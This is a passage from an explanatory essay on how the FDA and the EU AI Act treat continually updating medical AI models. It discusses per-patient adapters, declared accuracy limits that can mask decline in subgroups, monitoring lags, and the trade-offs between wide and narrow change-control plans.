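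Suppose a heart monitor trains an adapter on each patient's recordings and deletes it when the patient goes home. The FDA expects a plan to describe automatic changes and changes based on individual patients, and this device's updates are both. The EU exception covers systems that continue to learn but doesn't specify how long the learning must last. Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act exempts a change because it is temporary.

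Deleting the adapter after each hospital stay makes it easier to produce convincing evidence. Every patient starts with the same assessed model, so the maker can simulate thousands of separate stays and report how often adaptation made the monitor worse. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept this as an assessment of adapters that don't exist yet. Deletion also makes accidents harder to investigate, because if the monitor misses a heart attack and the adapter is then deleted, nobody can rerun the model that made the mistake. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it doesn't explicitly require the log to include temporary weights. A careful maker would keep a protected copy of the adapter for a limited time.

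The hardest case is a model that updates continually and keeps every change, while its maker promises that accuracy will stay within declared limits. The exception in Article 43(4) seems to apply, because it covers planned changes to a system's performance as well as to the system itself. The FDA similarly suggests boundaries for automatic updates. But it is open to interpretation whether declaring limits on accuracy is enough, or whether the maker must also describe the changes to the model.

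A limit on overall accuracy is not enough by itself. Suppose a manufacturer commits to a sensitivity of at least 90%. At approval, the model detects 92% of cases in both younger and older patients. After a year of updates, it detects 95% of cases in younger patients but only 75% in older ones. If 800 of every 1,000 ill patients are younger, the model detects 760 + 150 = 910 cases, so its sensitivity is 91% and still meets the limit. But it now misses 50 of the 200 older patients, up from 16. Such a change could affect compliance with the AI Act, whose requirements cover more than average accuracy. The declared limits would need to cover important patient groups separately, as well as robustness and the reliability of the model's stated confidence.

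The maker also has to know whether the model is within its limits. If confirmed diagnoses arrive a month late, a model that updates every hour could be outside them for weeks before anyone can tell. A plan could address this by allowing only as many updates as the maker can check, and by restoring the last checked version if the model breaks a limit. Updating under such a plan would be much closer to frequent retraining than to test-time adaptation.

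### Wide plans and narrow plans

Makers have reason to want plans that cover many possible changes, because waiting for a review can harm patients. Suppose a new scanner causes a model to miss two more cancers a week. If the maker needs 20 weeks to prepare a submission and get it through review, the model misses 40 more cancers in that time. If a plan already covers new scanners and the update takes four weeks, it misses eight more. The maker could also tell hospitals not to use the model with the new scanner until the update is ready, which prevents these errors but leaves doctors without the model's help.

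Schnurr argues for this kind of flexibility in the CERRE analysis. He warns that if regulators treat too many changes as substantial, providers may avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment, and he wants routine updates to stay outside the rule. He adds that providers can choose to define the initial assessment more widely, which means more work before release but less afterwards. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave CERRE support or input for the series. Companies like these could benefit from lighter rules, though CERRE says the members bear no responsibility for the content. In the US, Baumhardt, a regulatory expert at a law firm, thinks it unfortunate that makers can't set up a plan through a Special 510(k), a simpler kind of submission for changes to a maker's own device.

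The FDA favours narrower plans, with few changes, each specific enough to test. It considers most changes to a device's intended conditions or patients too difficult to assess in advance. With a broader plan, such as one that allowed any new architecture, trained on any data, as long as the model passed a certain test, reviewers could judge only the test. They couldn't anticipate the model's particular weaknesses, such as a tendency to recognise the hospital's scanner instead of the disease, and the test might not reveal them.

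The argument from speed is convincing when a maker knows what kind of problem will arise and can measure whether an update has solved it. The FDA's approach already allows updates of this kind, such as adding support for new scanners. The argument is much weaker for unrestricted adaptation, because unchecked updates may add errors as fast as they correct them. A plan can therefore reasonably allow frequent updates, provided it sets strict limits on what may change and strict tests that the model must pass.

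Even strict plans can let performance decline gradually if each update is slightly worse than the last. Schnurr suggests regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though he notes this would add work for providers. US law has a partial safeguard. When a maker uses a device with an authorised plan as the predicate for a new 510(k) submission, it must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan. Small losses under the plan therefore can't lower the standard for the next device. But once the FDA has cleared the modified version in a later submission, that version can also serve as a predicate, so the standard could still fall from one submission to the next.
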